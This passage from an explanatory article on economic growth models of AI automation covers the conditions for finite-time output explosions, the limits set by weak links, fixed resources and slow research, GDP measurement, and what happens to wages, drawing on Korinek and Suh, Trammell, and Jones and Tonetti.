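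Jones also asked how to spot such a substitution in future. According to the model's reply, each equation on its own is a Bernoulli equation, in which a variable's rate of change depends on a power of the variable itself. The usual way to solve one is to replace the variable with that variable raised to 1 minus that power. The steps are textbook material, and the useful idea was to apply the substitution to both equations at once.

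### When automation keeps advancing

The proofs so far hold α and β fixed. An actual economy would start below the threshold and cross it, if at all, as machines took over more tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) model that process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to perform the task. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. Production and research may involve different mixes of simple and complex tasks, so α and β can rise at different speeds even though the same advance in computing drives both.

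Their Proposition 11, in the notation used here, holds that once automation has reached the point where

β / ((1−α)(1−φ)) > 1

technology and output enter a path that becomes infinite in finite time. (The marginal product of labour in making goods becomes infinite too, a result that matters for wages.)

The proof compares the economy with a second one in which automation stops for good just after crossing the threshold. In the second economy, α and β are constant and the loop gain exceeds 1, so Trammell's proof applies and output becomes infinite at some date. The original economy keeps automating, which cannot lower its output because firms may still use people for any task that machines can do. Its output is therefore always at least as high as the second economy's, and becomes infinite no later.

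The result assumes that the economy saves a constant share of its output and divides its capital between production and research in constant proportions. It also assumes that capital does not depreciate and that the numbers of production workers and researchers are fixed. Adding depreciation would not move the threshold, as the argument about wear shows.

The assumption that the elasticity of substitution equals 1 matters far more. Korinek and Suh treat tasks as complements in most of their paper, but here they set the elasticity to 1 to keep the model tractable. Their proposition also leaves out fixed resources, which they expect will eventually limit both production and research.

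The share of tasks that machines must do to reach the threshold depends on how automation spreads. If machines do the same share of tasks in production and research (α = β), the threshold is (1−φ)/(2−φ). That is one third when φ is 0.5, one half when φ is zero and three quarters when φ is −2. If research lags behind production, as it might if research tasks are more complex on average, machines must do a larger share of production tasks. With φ at −2 and β half as large as α, the economy crosses the threshold when machines do about 86 per cent of production tasks and 43 per cent of research tasks.

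The condition also depends on the form of the ideas production function, in which the rate of progress at a given level of technology is proportional to research effort. Growth theorists disagree about whether research works like this.

*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as its best guess that most of the long decline in progress per researcher comes from ideas getting harder to find, as the equation with φ below 1 implies. It notes that many growth theorists favour other explanations. In some of those rival models, which Trammell and Korinek review, progress has a maximum rate that extra research cannot raise, so automating research cannot make technology infinite.

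Treating technology as a single stock is another simplification. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors that benefit from one another's discoveries. The model includes technological feedback, in which progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

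### Why automating production can offset hard-to-find ideas

Rearranging the condition γ > 1 gives the share of production tasks that machines must do:

α > 1 − β/(1−φ)

If β = 0.5 and φ = −2, machines do half of research and ideas get harder to find quite quickly. The required share is then 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

When α is 0.83, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1−0.83), or about 6 per cent. Because machines do half of research, this raises research input by 3 per cent. With φ at −2, technology that is 1 per cent more advanced needs exactly that much more research input to keep growing at the same rate. If α is any higher, capital rises by more than 6 per cent, and growth speeds up.

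Harder ideas raise the required share but never push it to 1:

| φ | Required α if β = 1 | if β = 0.5 | if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | above 0.5 | above 0.9 |
| −2 | above 0.67 | above 0.83 | above 0.97 |
| −5 | above 0.83 | above 0.92 | above 0.98 |
| −9 | above 0.9 | above 0.95 | above 0.99 |

Automating production can have this effect because the multiplier 1/(1−α), where α is the share of production tasks that are automated, has no upper limit. As people do fewer of these tasks, machines come closer to reproducing themselves without help, and a given improvement in technology eventually brings more capital. The multiplier is 10 at 90 per cent automation and 100 at 99 per cent.

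Research has no such multiplier, because β cannot exceed 1 if it is a share of tasks. With α at one third, fully automating research gives a loop gain of 1.5/(1−φ), which exceeds 1 only if φ is above −0.5. If φ is −2, the loop gain is just 0.5, and even research without any people in it cannot set off a blow-up until machines do two thirds of production. (Full automation might not even bring β up to 1. Trammell and Korinek note that research is hard to split among many workers at once, which lowers the return to adding more of them, though large integrated AI systems might suffer less from this than separate human brains do.)

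Korinek and Suh call it remarkable that sufficiently automated production leads to a type II singularity for any finite values of the other two parameters. One exception is β = 0, which means people do all the research. The loop gain is then zero for every α below 1, and even fully automating production leads only to a type I explosion.

Fully automating production is enough to cause a Type II singularity for any positive β. The formula for γ then divides by zero, but the model's equations remain valid. Capital grows at the rate sA, and technology eventually rises in proportion to K^(β/(2−φ)). However negative φ is, the growth rate of capital therefore rises with a positive power of capital, so capital becomes infinite in finite time.

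In this model, an economy in which machines do all the work in both production and research therefore always has a type II singularity, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. In a review of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Trammell argues that this could have been its headline result and complains that the chapter does not quite state it.

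## What keeps output from becoming infinite?

Because infinite output is impossible, at least one assumption behind a type II path must fail before the blow-up date T. The loop-gain condition assumes that the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 1, that land and energy can be left out, that research can speed up without limit, and that output can be treated as a single good. Any of these could fail, and some would fail much earlier on the path than others. When one fails, the economy could be growing very fast or hardly faster than today.

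### Tasks that only people can do

In the Cobb-Douglas form, enough machines can make up for any shortage of labour. If tasks are complements, with an elasticity ε below 1, they cannot. Suppose output combines a fixed amount of human work, set to 1, with a growing machine input X:

Y = (1 + X^(−q))^(−1/q), where q = (1 − ε)/ε

As X grows, X^(−q) shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1, which it can never exceed.

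Now let X grow hyperbolically, as (T − t)^(−m). Saved output could not pay for this, since output is finite, but AI systems that improve themselves might bring it about, as in the example of cognitive and physical tasks from Aghion and colleagues. The growth rate of output is then:

Ẏ/Y = m (T − t)^(mq−1) / (1 + (T − t)^(mq))

If mq, which equals m(1 − ε)/ε, is below 1, this growth rate becomes infinite at T even though output does not.

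Output growth equals the growth rate of X multiplied by X's share of total costs. If that share is 10 per cent, for example, 1 per cent more X raises output by 0.1 per cent. The growth rate of X is m/(T − t), which rises without limit, but X also becomes so cheap that its cost share falls towards zero. With m = 2, the share falls slowly enough for output growth to diverge only if ε is above two thirds. Growth therefore diverges when ε is 0.8 (mq is 0.5), but not when ε is 0.5 (mq is 2).

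Here are both cases, with time scaled so that X equals the human input 100 years before T:

| Time left | Growth of X | Output if ε = 0.8 | Output growth | Output if ε = 0.5 | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2% | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 25 years | 8% | 3.2 | 2.7% | 1.9 | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 200% | 10.9 | 18% | 2.0 | 0.02% |
| 4 days | 20,000% | 15.4 | 198% | 2.0 | almost 0 |
| none | infinite | 16 | infinite | 2 | 0 |

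The growth rate can become infinite with only a modest rise in output, because the fastest growth can be very brief. With ε at 0.8, for example, the growth rate passes every finite level, but output rises by only 46 per cent over the whole of the last year and then stops.

This is the case, mentioned earlier, that fits neither of the original definitions and counts here as type I.

### How much weak links hold back

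Economists call tasks that limit output in this way bottlenecks or weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. The model is named after the cheap rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although its other parts worked.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share c of total costs, output rises by a factor of:

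(1/(1 − c))^(ε/(1−ε))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With ε equal to 1, every entry in the table would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which infinitely productive cognitive work makes the economy only about a fifth richer. (Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19 per cent from a later version of the argument, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure if ε is 0.2.)

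The history of computing gives some support to the view that tasks left to people can limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that even with computers, people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year.

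The condition that nothing else changes matters a lot, however. If machines take over all cognitive work, the people who did it could move into the remaining human tasks. Suppose they all did, and were as good at those tasks as the people already there. Labour in those tasks would double, and with ε at 0.3 the gain would be about 48 per cent instead of 19, which is still finite.

Complementarity also changes the loop gain, because α, capital's share of costs, is no longer fixed. It falls as machines become plentiful and rises as they take over new tasks. A blow-up now requires automation to keep advancing fast enough to offset the fall in α.

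Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, and firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines take over every task by some date, output becomes infinite in finite time.

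In the case between these, the human share of tasks dwindles towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then explodes if a number Φ, the counterpart of the loop gain, exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If that gap persists, Φ is 0.95 and, with the population growing by 1 per cent a year, economic growth would climb extremely slowly to 19 per cent a year and stay there. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, Φ is 2.06 and growth explodes.

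Growth rises gradually at first, even in the simulation where income can become infinite. In the March 2026 version of this fast simulation, growth starts at 4.2 per cent and is close to 10 per cent after 20 years. Income becomes infinite after about 40 years unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slow simulation, income per person after 40 years is only 13 per cent above its old trend. In a May 2026 talk, Jones summed up newer runs by saying that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!"

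These numbers are sensitive to the estimates behind them. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks of each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set ε at 0.5 and used different values for several other estimates. Φ was 1.40 for the same sector in that draft, so ordinary historical progress was enough for an explosion.

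### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Critics of the simulations mostly accept the equations but dispute how long people will remain the weak link. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks at once. Real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones's own account supports this, since scarcity makes weak links earn high returns. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, so that slow-growing human labour would no longer hold back every unautomated task.

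Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that general-purpose robots could make this happen around the end of this decade. It forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The forecast assumes that robots will learn physical tasks about as quickly as AI systems have learned cognitive ones, which is a large extrapolation. But the historical data in the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly reflect a recent change.

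Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may continue to do some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, calming an elderly patient with dementia and playing professional sport. None of these is obviously needed to build machines or discover technology. If people stay essential only in such services, the loop between capital and research could run without human labor. The economy could then produce machines at an exploding rate while total output, which includes the services, remained finite.

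### Land, energy and other fixed resources

Output becomes infinite in the previous section's worked case even though labour is fixed. A fixed supply of land or energy need not prevent this either if the Cobb-Douglas form holds.

Suppose a resource earns 5 per cent of income. If that 5 per cent comes out of labour's share, α stays at one half and the loop gain stays at 2. If it comes out of capital's share in both production and research, α and β drop to 0.45 and the loop gain drops to about 1.6, which is still above 1. If use of the resource falls by 1 per cent a year, that directly lowers output growth by only 0.05 percentage points.

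A fixed resource weakens the earlier result that full automation of production and research leads to a blow-up however negative φ is. If the resource has a 5 per cent share in both, α and β cannot exceed 0.95, and a blow-up requires φ to be above −18. A blow-up is therefore still possible even if ideas get much harder to find.

The weak point of this reasoning is the elasticity of 1, which lets output per unit of the resource rise without limit. At that elasticity, an economy with enough capital could make a thousand times as many cars with the same energy. Real processes have physical minimums, since it takes some energy to melt steel or lift a load. In the extreme case, every unit of output needs at least e units of a resource with a fixed supply N, so output can never exceed N/e, no matter how good the machines become.

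For elasticities between 0 and 1, output stays finite even if everything except one resource becomes infinitely abundant. If that resource had a 5 per cent cost share today, output would rise 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, 20-fold at 0.5 and 8,000-fold at 0.75 (last row of the weak-links table). The small cost share today is therefore a poor guide to the limit on output. As other inputs became plentiful, the owners of the resource would receive a growing share of income, eventually nearly all of it.

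Better technology can postpone the limit by saving resources, and investment can expand supplies that can still grow, such as solar power, but neither removes physical limits. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the constraints that bind after 2030, but at growth rates far above today's.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) considers a wider range of scarce goods, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch. Trammell gives about a 1 in 3 chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP growth before it has risen more than tenfold. Most of these goods are not needed to produce anything else. They would slow GDP growth only because people would spend a growing share of their income on them, and a ban on renting out beaches and artefacts would make measured growth faster.

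### Limits on research

In a fully automated economy with ample resources, output can become infinite in finite time even if ideas get harder to find. Ruling this out requires a stricter limit, such as a maximum level of technology or a maximum speed at which technology can improve.

A limit on the level of technology prevents both types of explosion. If technology can never exceed some value Ā, growth eventually stops in an economy where a constant number of people still do some production tasks. In a fully automated economy, each machine can build at most Ā new machines a year, and output growth settles at sĀ − δ, which is ordinary exponential growth.

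Growth could still be very fast. Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, given enough food and space, and treats this as a loose lower bound on how fast machines could multiply. The bound is loose because evolution did not optimise for speed alone, and because an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself, while machines could split the work across a long chain of specialised factories. Trammell also cites an argument by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar that robots copying themselves ever faster would probably reach roughly this rate before natural resources ran short.

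A speed limit on research would keep output finite. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* suggests that perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If technology can grow by at most g a year, automating research raises technology's growth rate to g. If people still do part of production, output growth then settles at g/(1 − α). If production is fully automated too, output follows the type I path described earlier.

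Second-wave models are growth models in which a larger population of researchers spreads out over more products, so progress on each product does not speed up. Alwyn Young published the first of them in 1998. As Trammell describes it, progress in Young's model depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers, so going from a million researchers to a trillion would make progress only about 26 per cent faster.

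But Trammell also found that almost all the later models in this family oddly imply that concentrating all researchers on a rapidly shrinking range of products would produce infinite GDP in as little time as one likes, because each researcher contributes so much to a product. Either returns to research on a single product must diminish severely, as Young assumed, or economies have always wasted enormous opportunities because each innovator needs a monopoly on something new. Trammell finds the second explanation much less plausible. If it were true, though, automated researchers that coordinated better than human firms could bring extremely fast growth without being more numerous or more capable than past human researchers. So second-wave theory does not always count against an explosion.

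Research can have its own weak links. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machine work and human work, where research tasks are complements. Making the machines 1 per cent better speeds up progress by 1 per cent times their share of the laboratory's spending. That share shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory spends more of its budget on people doing what machines cannot.

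If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at half the tasks, the paper's formula still gives progress at most four times as fast as with people alone, at unchanged wages. If machines become infinitely good at 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 100 times. Production has weak links too, so the economy faces what Benjamin Jones calls "double bottlenecks".

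Time may be the scarcest input. A clinical trial with a ten-year follow-up takes ten years, however many researchers work on it. Trammell points out that natural resources may run short before growth becomes extremely fast if machines can fill the world with one generation of robots before anyone invents the next.

Faster innovation may also discourage innovators. A firm that spends money on a new product has to recover that money before a better product takes its customers. If the product earns a tenth of its cost each year, the firm needs at least ten years, and near a blow-up date it would have far less time. The models avoid this problem by assuming that the economy always devotes a fixed share of its resources to research.

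On a hyperbolic path, faster obsolescence need not make research less profitable. When the time left until T halves, a product keeps its market for half as long, but inventing it also takes half as long, and the market is much larger. If profits and research spending remain constant shares of output, the ratio of profits to spending need not fall, even after allowing for a higher interest rate. Fixed delays would change this, because a firm that needs six months to build a factory or obtain a permit cannot profit from a product that becomes obsolete in three. Public funding could make up for the lost profits, but it would not shorten the delays.

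### Goods can explode while GDP does not

The growth models treat output as a quantity of one good. To measure GDP growth, statisticians have to combine millions of goods, so they average the goods' growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. This works well if people divide their spending in the same proportions whatever their income, but they don't, and Trammell shows that GDP can then give a very misleading picture of technological progress.

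Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1 per cent a year. People have a limited appetite for either good. As food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1, even though everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

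Trammell's more extreme example has an endless series of goods, numbered n. At time t, a unit of resources can produce 1/(n − t) units of good n, so productivity in making that good grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at t = n, when the good becomes free. Consuming x units of a good gives satisfaction of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1, so people eventually want other things.

At any date, people spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within the next unit of time. Let i be the time until a particular good becomes free. With the budget that Trammell chooses, three quantities follow:

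- people buy −ln i units of the good
- its weight in total spending is −4i ln i
- its consumption grows at a rate of 1/(−i ln i)

The weight times the growth rate is 4 for every good i. Adding this up over all the goods that people buy, from i = 0 to i = 1, gives constant GDP growth of 400 per cent per unit of time. If the unit is 200 years, GDP grows by 2 per cent a year for ever, while one good after another becomes infinitely abundant.

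Trammell built the example to produce this result, and different assumptions about tastes would give slower or faster growth. But the mechanism is familiar. Readers can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but they spend their money on new books. A related theory, Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023), explains steady GDP growth by a constant flow of new goods, without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild. He died of an infection in 1836 despite enormous wealth, and more of the goods that existed then would not have helped him.

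This mechanism affects only whether the explosion would show up in GDP, whereas scarce energy and slow research limit what an economy can make. A forecast that GDP will not explode is therefore compatible with machines multiplying at a tremendous rate, and Trammell thinks it would be absurd to say that bottlenecks had prevented radical change in such a world.

### How much acceleration fits below a limit

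If output has a ceiling, the growth rate an economy reaches on the way there depends on how sharply the path accelerates. Take two hyperbolic paths that both start at 2 per cent growth. On the first, output is proportional to (T − t)^(−2), as in the earlier comparison with type I growth. On the second it is proportional to (T − t)^(−7), as in the half-automated economy. For simplicity, let the limit have no effect until output reaches it:

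| Ceiling on output | First path: growth rate on arrival | Year | Second path: growth rate on arrival | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the starting level | 8.9% | 78 | 3.1% | 122 |
| 8,000 times the starting level | 179% | 99 | 7.2% | 253 |

If output could not exceed 20 times today's level, the second economy would be growing by little more than 3 per cent a year when it reached that ceiling, after more than a century of acceleration. In practice, scarcity would build up gradually and slow growth before then. The first economy's growth would become recognisably explosive under the higher ceiling, but only in the last few years before reaching it.

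Trammell gives even odds that GDP growth will peak at no more than about ten times its current rate. A ceiling may have no visible effect for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that can never automate its last few tasks and one that eventually automates everything follow almost the same path for 75 years.

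## What happens to wages as output diverges?

The average wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker:

wage = labour share × Y/L

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Infinite output therefore doesn't determine what happens to wages, because the labour share can go to zero at the same time.

In the half-automated economy from earlier, output rises 128-fold each time the number of years left before T halves. If the labour share halved over the same period, wages would rise 64-fold. If it fell to 1/128 of its previous level, wages would stay constant, and if it fell faster than that, wages would fall toward zero even as output diverged. Economists have built models in which wages rise, stagnate or fall, and these differ mainly in their assumptions about machines.

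### When machines take over more of the tasks

In a Cobb-Douglas economy with a fixed α, the labour share stays at 1 − α, so wages rise in proportion to output. In the half-automated economy, wages also rise 128-fold each time the time left before T halves, and become infinite at T.

If α rises, the share falls, and wages can go either way for a while. In Zeira's task model, with the constants put back in, the wage is:

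wage = A × ((K/α) / (L/(1−α)))^α

The fraction compares the machines in each automated task with the people in each human one. Automating another task raises output if machines are plentiful, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. With ten machines per worker and A set to 1:

| Share of tasks automated (α) | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 70% | 2.6 |
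| 0.5 | 6.3 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 20% | 2.1 |
| 0.91 or more | 11 | 9% | 1 |

Wages can rise and then fall abruptly when tasks are strong complements. With ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent.

Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the labour share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker. In the economy in the table, wages peak at a labour share of about 46 per cent. With a hundred machines per worker, they would peak at about 28 per cent, so wages can keep rising as labour's share falls if the economy keeps accumulating capital.

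Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is still above its wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, and that its decline accounts for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates are less reliable than the theorem because the formula compares dollars of capital with hours of work, so counting capital in thousands of dollars would change the answer and could reverse its sign. Autor and Kausik also warn that wages would fall if the labour share fell because firms gained market power.

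In this model, wages grow without bound on a type II path, even as automation rises. The fraction in the wage formula never drops below 1, because firms would employ people alongside machines in the automated tasks before that happened. The wage is therefore at least A, which becomes infinite at T.

### When machines can do every task

Once machines can do everything as well as people, one for one, output depends only on their combined number:

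Y = A(K + L)

wage = A

labour share = L/(K + L)

The wage depends on technology, and labour's share depends on the number of machines per worker. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, reports a similar separation in simulations of a more complicated model. If both A and K become infinite, wages go to infinity while labour's share goes to zero.

Wages do much worse without automated research. Korinek and Suh hold A constant in most of their paper, so the wage ends up at a fixed level however much capital the economy accumulates. Their starting values imply an initial wage of about 2.8 times A. When machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse to A before automation is complete. This leaves them about 64 per cent below their starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. When full automation takes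 five years, wages collapse after about three.

Wages can recover if some tasks remain for people. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks. Wages collapse at first but start to rise around the ninth year, when the economy has enough capital for labour to become scarce again.

Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages end up at A if that percentage is above 18. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages grow forever, but more slowly than output, so labour's share goes to zero. (In the published proposition the share goes to one, which cannot be right if output outgrows wages.) At 9 per cent or less, wages and output eventually grow at the same rate.

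Automated research changes the result because technology, A, itself starts to rise. Once the loop gain exceeds 1, A becomes infinite in finite time. The wage cannot fall below A, so it becomes infinite too.

Matching exponents as before shows that, with α = 1, technology near the blow-up date is proportional to 1/(T − t), whatever the values of β and φ. The wage therefore doubles each time the time left halves. It grows at 10 per cent a year when a decade is left and at 100 per cent a year when one year is left. If β is 1 and φ is zero, each halving also raises capital fourfold and output eightfold, so labour's share falls to a quarter of its previous level.

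The reversal could still leave workers worse off for a long time. If the wage has dropped from 2.8 times A to A, technology must improve 2.8-fold before workers earn what they did before the drop. On this path, that takes 64 per cent of the time remaining until T. If the collapse came 50 years before T, wages would stay below their old level for 32 years.

The proposition covers only people who make final output. Korinek and Suh give research a fixed workforce that cannot move into production, and they don't derive its wages. Researchers' pay would rise in proportion to output if people kept a fixed share of research tasks, laboratories paid both people and machines their marginal products, and machines earned the same rent in both sectors. The proof doesn't need these additional assumptions.

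### How many machines it takes to replace a worker

So far one machine has always done the work of one person, so every improvement in technology has benefited both equally. More generally, if firms use both people and machines for the same task, the two must cost the same for the same work:

wage = rent on a machine × number of machines needed to replace a worker

On a type II path with a constant saving rate, output per unit of capital rises without limit, because otherwise capital could not grow ever faster. The rent on each unit of capital then rises without limit too, as long as capital's share of income doesn't fall toward zero. But if machines improve and people don't, it takes fewer and fewer machines to replace a worker.

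Let M be what one machine produces in a year and H what one person produces:

Y = MK + HL

The rent on a machine is M, and replacing a worker takes H/M machines, so the wage is H. If research raises only M, output can become infinite in finite time while the wage stays constant.

Something close to this happens in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026). Whenever firms carry out a task, they generate data that make machines better at it but don't change people's productivity. When the economy also accumulates capital, growth explodes in finite time while long-run wages stagnate.

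With capital fixed, Farboodi and colleagues find that workers do worse when tasks are complements than when they are substitutes, even though complementarity makes scarce human work valuable. Complementarity also makes firms produce more of the tasks that machines do badly, which generates the data needed to automate them. If the data from one task don't help with others, wages rise without limit only when tasks are such close substitutes that the economy never automates some of them.

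Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes the opposite assumption about replacing workers, that the computing power needed to reproduce each human skill settles at a fixed amount above zero. Wages then converge to the price of that much computing power. Total computing power keeps growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers an economy might eventually build. Ten billion brains at that speed would supply one part in 10^26 of the computers' total.

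Wages are constant in the long run in Restrepo's basic model, but the output equation in his extension to automated science implies that they rise with technology, because technology there multiplies what people produce as well as what computers produce. If φ is −2 and computing power grows by 30 per cent a year, wages would grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 40 per cent. There is no blow-up, because computing power grows at a rate set outside the model. If higher output paid for faster growth in computing power, the feedback loop from the earlier sections would return, and wages could diverge as they do in Korinek and Suh.

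Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before automation. If a small group of workers left the new economy and went back to producing in the old way, they could make as much as they used to. Because markets already allocate everything efficiently, their departure could not raise total output, so they must have been earning at least that much in the new economy.

This guarantee is weaker in practice. The old economy in the proof has no computing power, so its workers need only each other's labor. Real workers also use equipment, land and energy, and would have to compete with the automated economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges the problem for other scarce resources, but thinks it is limited because advanced AI would also help expand their supply.

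Competition for equipment alone can push wages down. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors. In one, robots produce without people, and each unit of capital yields M. In the other, people work with equipment under a Cobb-Douglas function. Firms move capital between the sectors until it earns the same in both, so when robots improve, only the most productive equipment is still worth keeping. The wage is then proportional to:

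H × M^(−α/(1−α))

If α is one third, making robots four times as productive halves the wage. If M rises without limit and H stays fixed, wages fall towards zero as output goes to infinity. Wages avoid falling only if H grows at least α/(1−α) times as fast as M, or half as fast in this example.

### A fixed resource

A resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, can push wages down even when people and machines are equally productive. Suppose the resource N earns a share θ of income:

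Y = A (K + L)^(1−θ) N^θ

wage = (1−θ) A (N/(K + L))^θ

Each additional machine leaves less of the resource for every other machine and every person. With A constant, the economy accumulates capital until the rent on a machine only just covers depreciation and the return savers require. Proposition 10 in Korinek and Suh shows that the wage falls to the level of this rent. With their values of 10 per cent for depreciation and 4 per cent for the required return, the wage ends up at 0.14, compared with 0.5 after a collapse without the fixed resource. Labour's share settles at (1−θ)L/(K + L).

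This happens even if people always have some tasks left, as long as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. In Korinek and Suh's slow-automation scenario, wages rise for ever, but when they add a resource with a 10 per cent share, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than machines.

Proposition 10, however, assumes constant technology, so output levels off rather than following a type II path. Korinek and Suh do not combine the fixed resource with automated research, but the formulas above imply the result. If the resource's share is small enough for the loop gain to exceed 1, output per machine and rents rise without limit. The wage equals the rent in this model, so it also becomes infinite. The fixed resource permanently holds wages down only if it also prevents output from diverging, or if progress favours machines over people.

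In the second case, the outcome depends on how closely machines can substitute for people. Trammell and Korinek's condition for wages to rise when all progress improves machines amounts to an elasticity of substitution below 1/θ, where θ is the resource's share. For a resource with a 5 per cent share, the limit is 20, so even slight complementarity between people and machines is enough to raise wages. If they are perfect substitutes, wages fall slowly, by about 38 per cent for a 10,000-fold rise in output.

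Other inputs can act as the fixed resource for a time. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), ordinary capital has an exponent of about one third, and more AI capital raises wages only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below about 3. Labour's share falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, so between those two values wages rise while the share falls. At the paper's baseline values, 10 per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, so labour's share falls by about 1 per cent.

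### Why theory alone cannot predict the direction

The 2025 revision of the survey by Trammell and Korinek summarises the long-run effects of automating production. These are the rows that include wages:

| Economy | Output growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour, imperfect substitutes | double-exponential | goes to zero | double-exponential growth |
| Capital and labour, perfect substitutes | double-exponential | goes to zero | stagnant |
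| Machines can build machines, but consumer goods still need people | double-exponential | ambiguous | double-exponential growth |
| Fixed resource, imperfect substitutes | faster than before | goes to zero | ambiguous |
| Fixed resource, perfect substitutes | faster than before | goes to zero | go to zero |

"Imperfect substitutes" here means that the elasticity ε is above 1 but finite, and that all progress improves machines. In the first row, the wage is proportional to Y^(1/ε). If output rises 10,000-fold, wages rise 100-fold with an elasticity of 2, but only 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 10. At any finite elasticity, the wage becomes infinite if output does. The second row is the limiting case of infinite elasticity, where the exponent is zero and the wage stays at H.

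In the third row, machines can make more machines without human labour, but producing consumer goods requires both labour and machines. If the elasticity in the consumer goods sector is exactly 1, labour keeps a constant share of the sector's income, and wages rise with consumption. The last two rows add the fixed resource from the previous section.

All five rows describe economies in which people or outside forces, rather than automated research, determine the pace of technological progress. The table also has rows for automated research, some with hyperbolic growth, but their wage and share columns are blank. Trammell and Korinek expect production to remain the main influence on wages and shares.

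Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that the prediction that robots will lower wages depends on crowding, for example because each worker or robot has less land to work with. People with strong opinions on the question often overlook this assumption. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a day's work, it becomes very valuable, and power companies can charge accordingly, so a robot that runs on one will not necessarily undercut a person earning a decent wage, as many assume. Adding robots is then like adding people, and a larger population need not lower anyone's wage if capital and everything else expand in proportion.

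In Trammell's experience, economists tend to make a different mistake. They reason that if capital complements labour even slightly, accumulating more of it must raise wages. That is true if all capital is alike, but in the two-sector economy, better robots can draw capital away from the equipment that people use.

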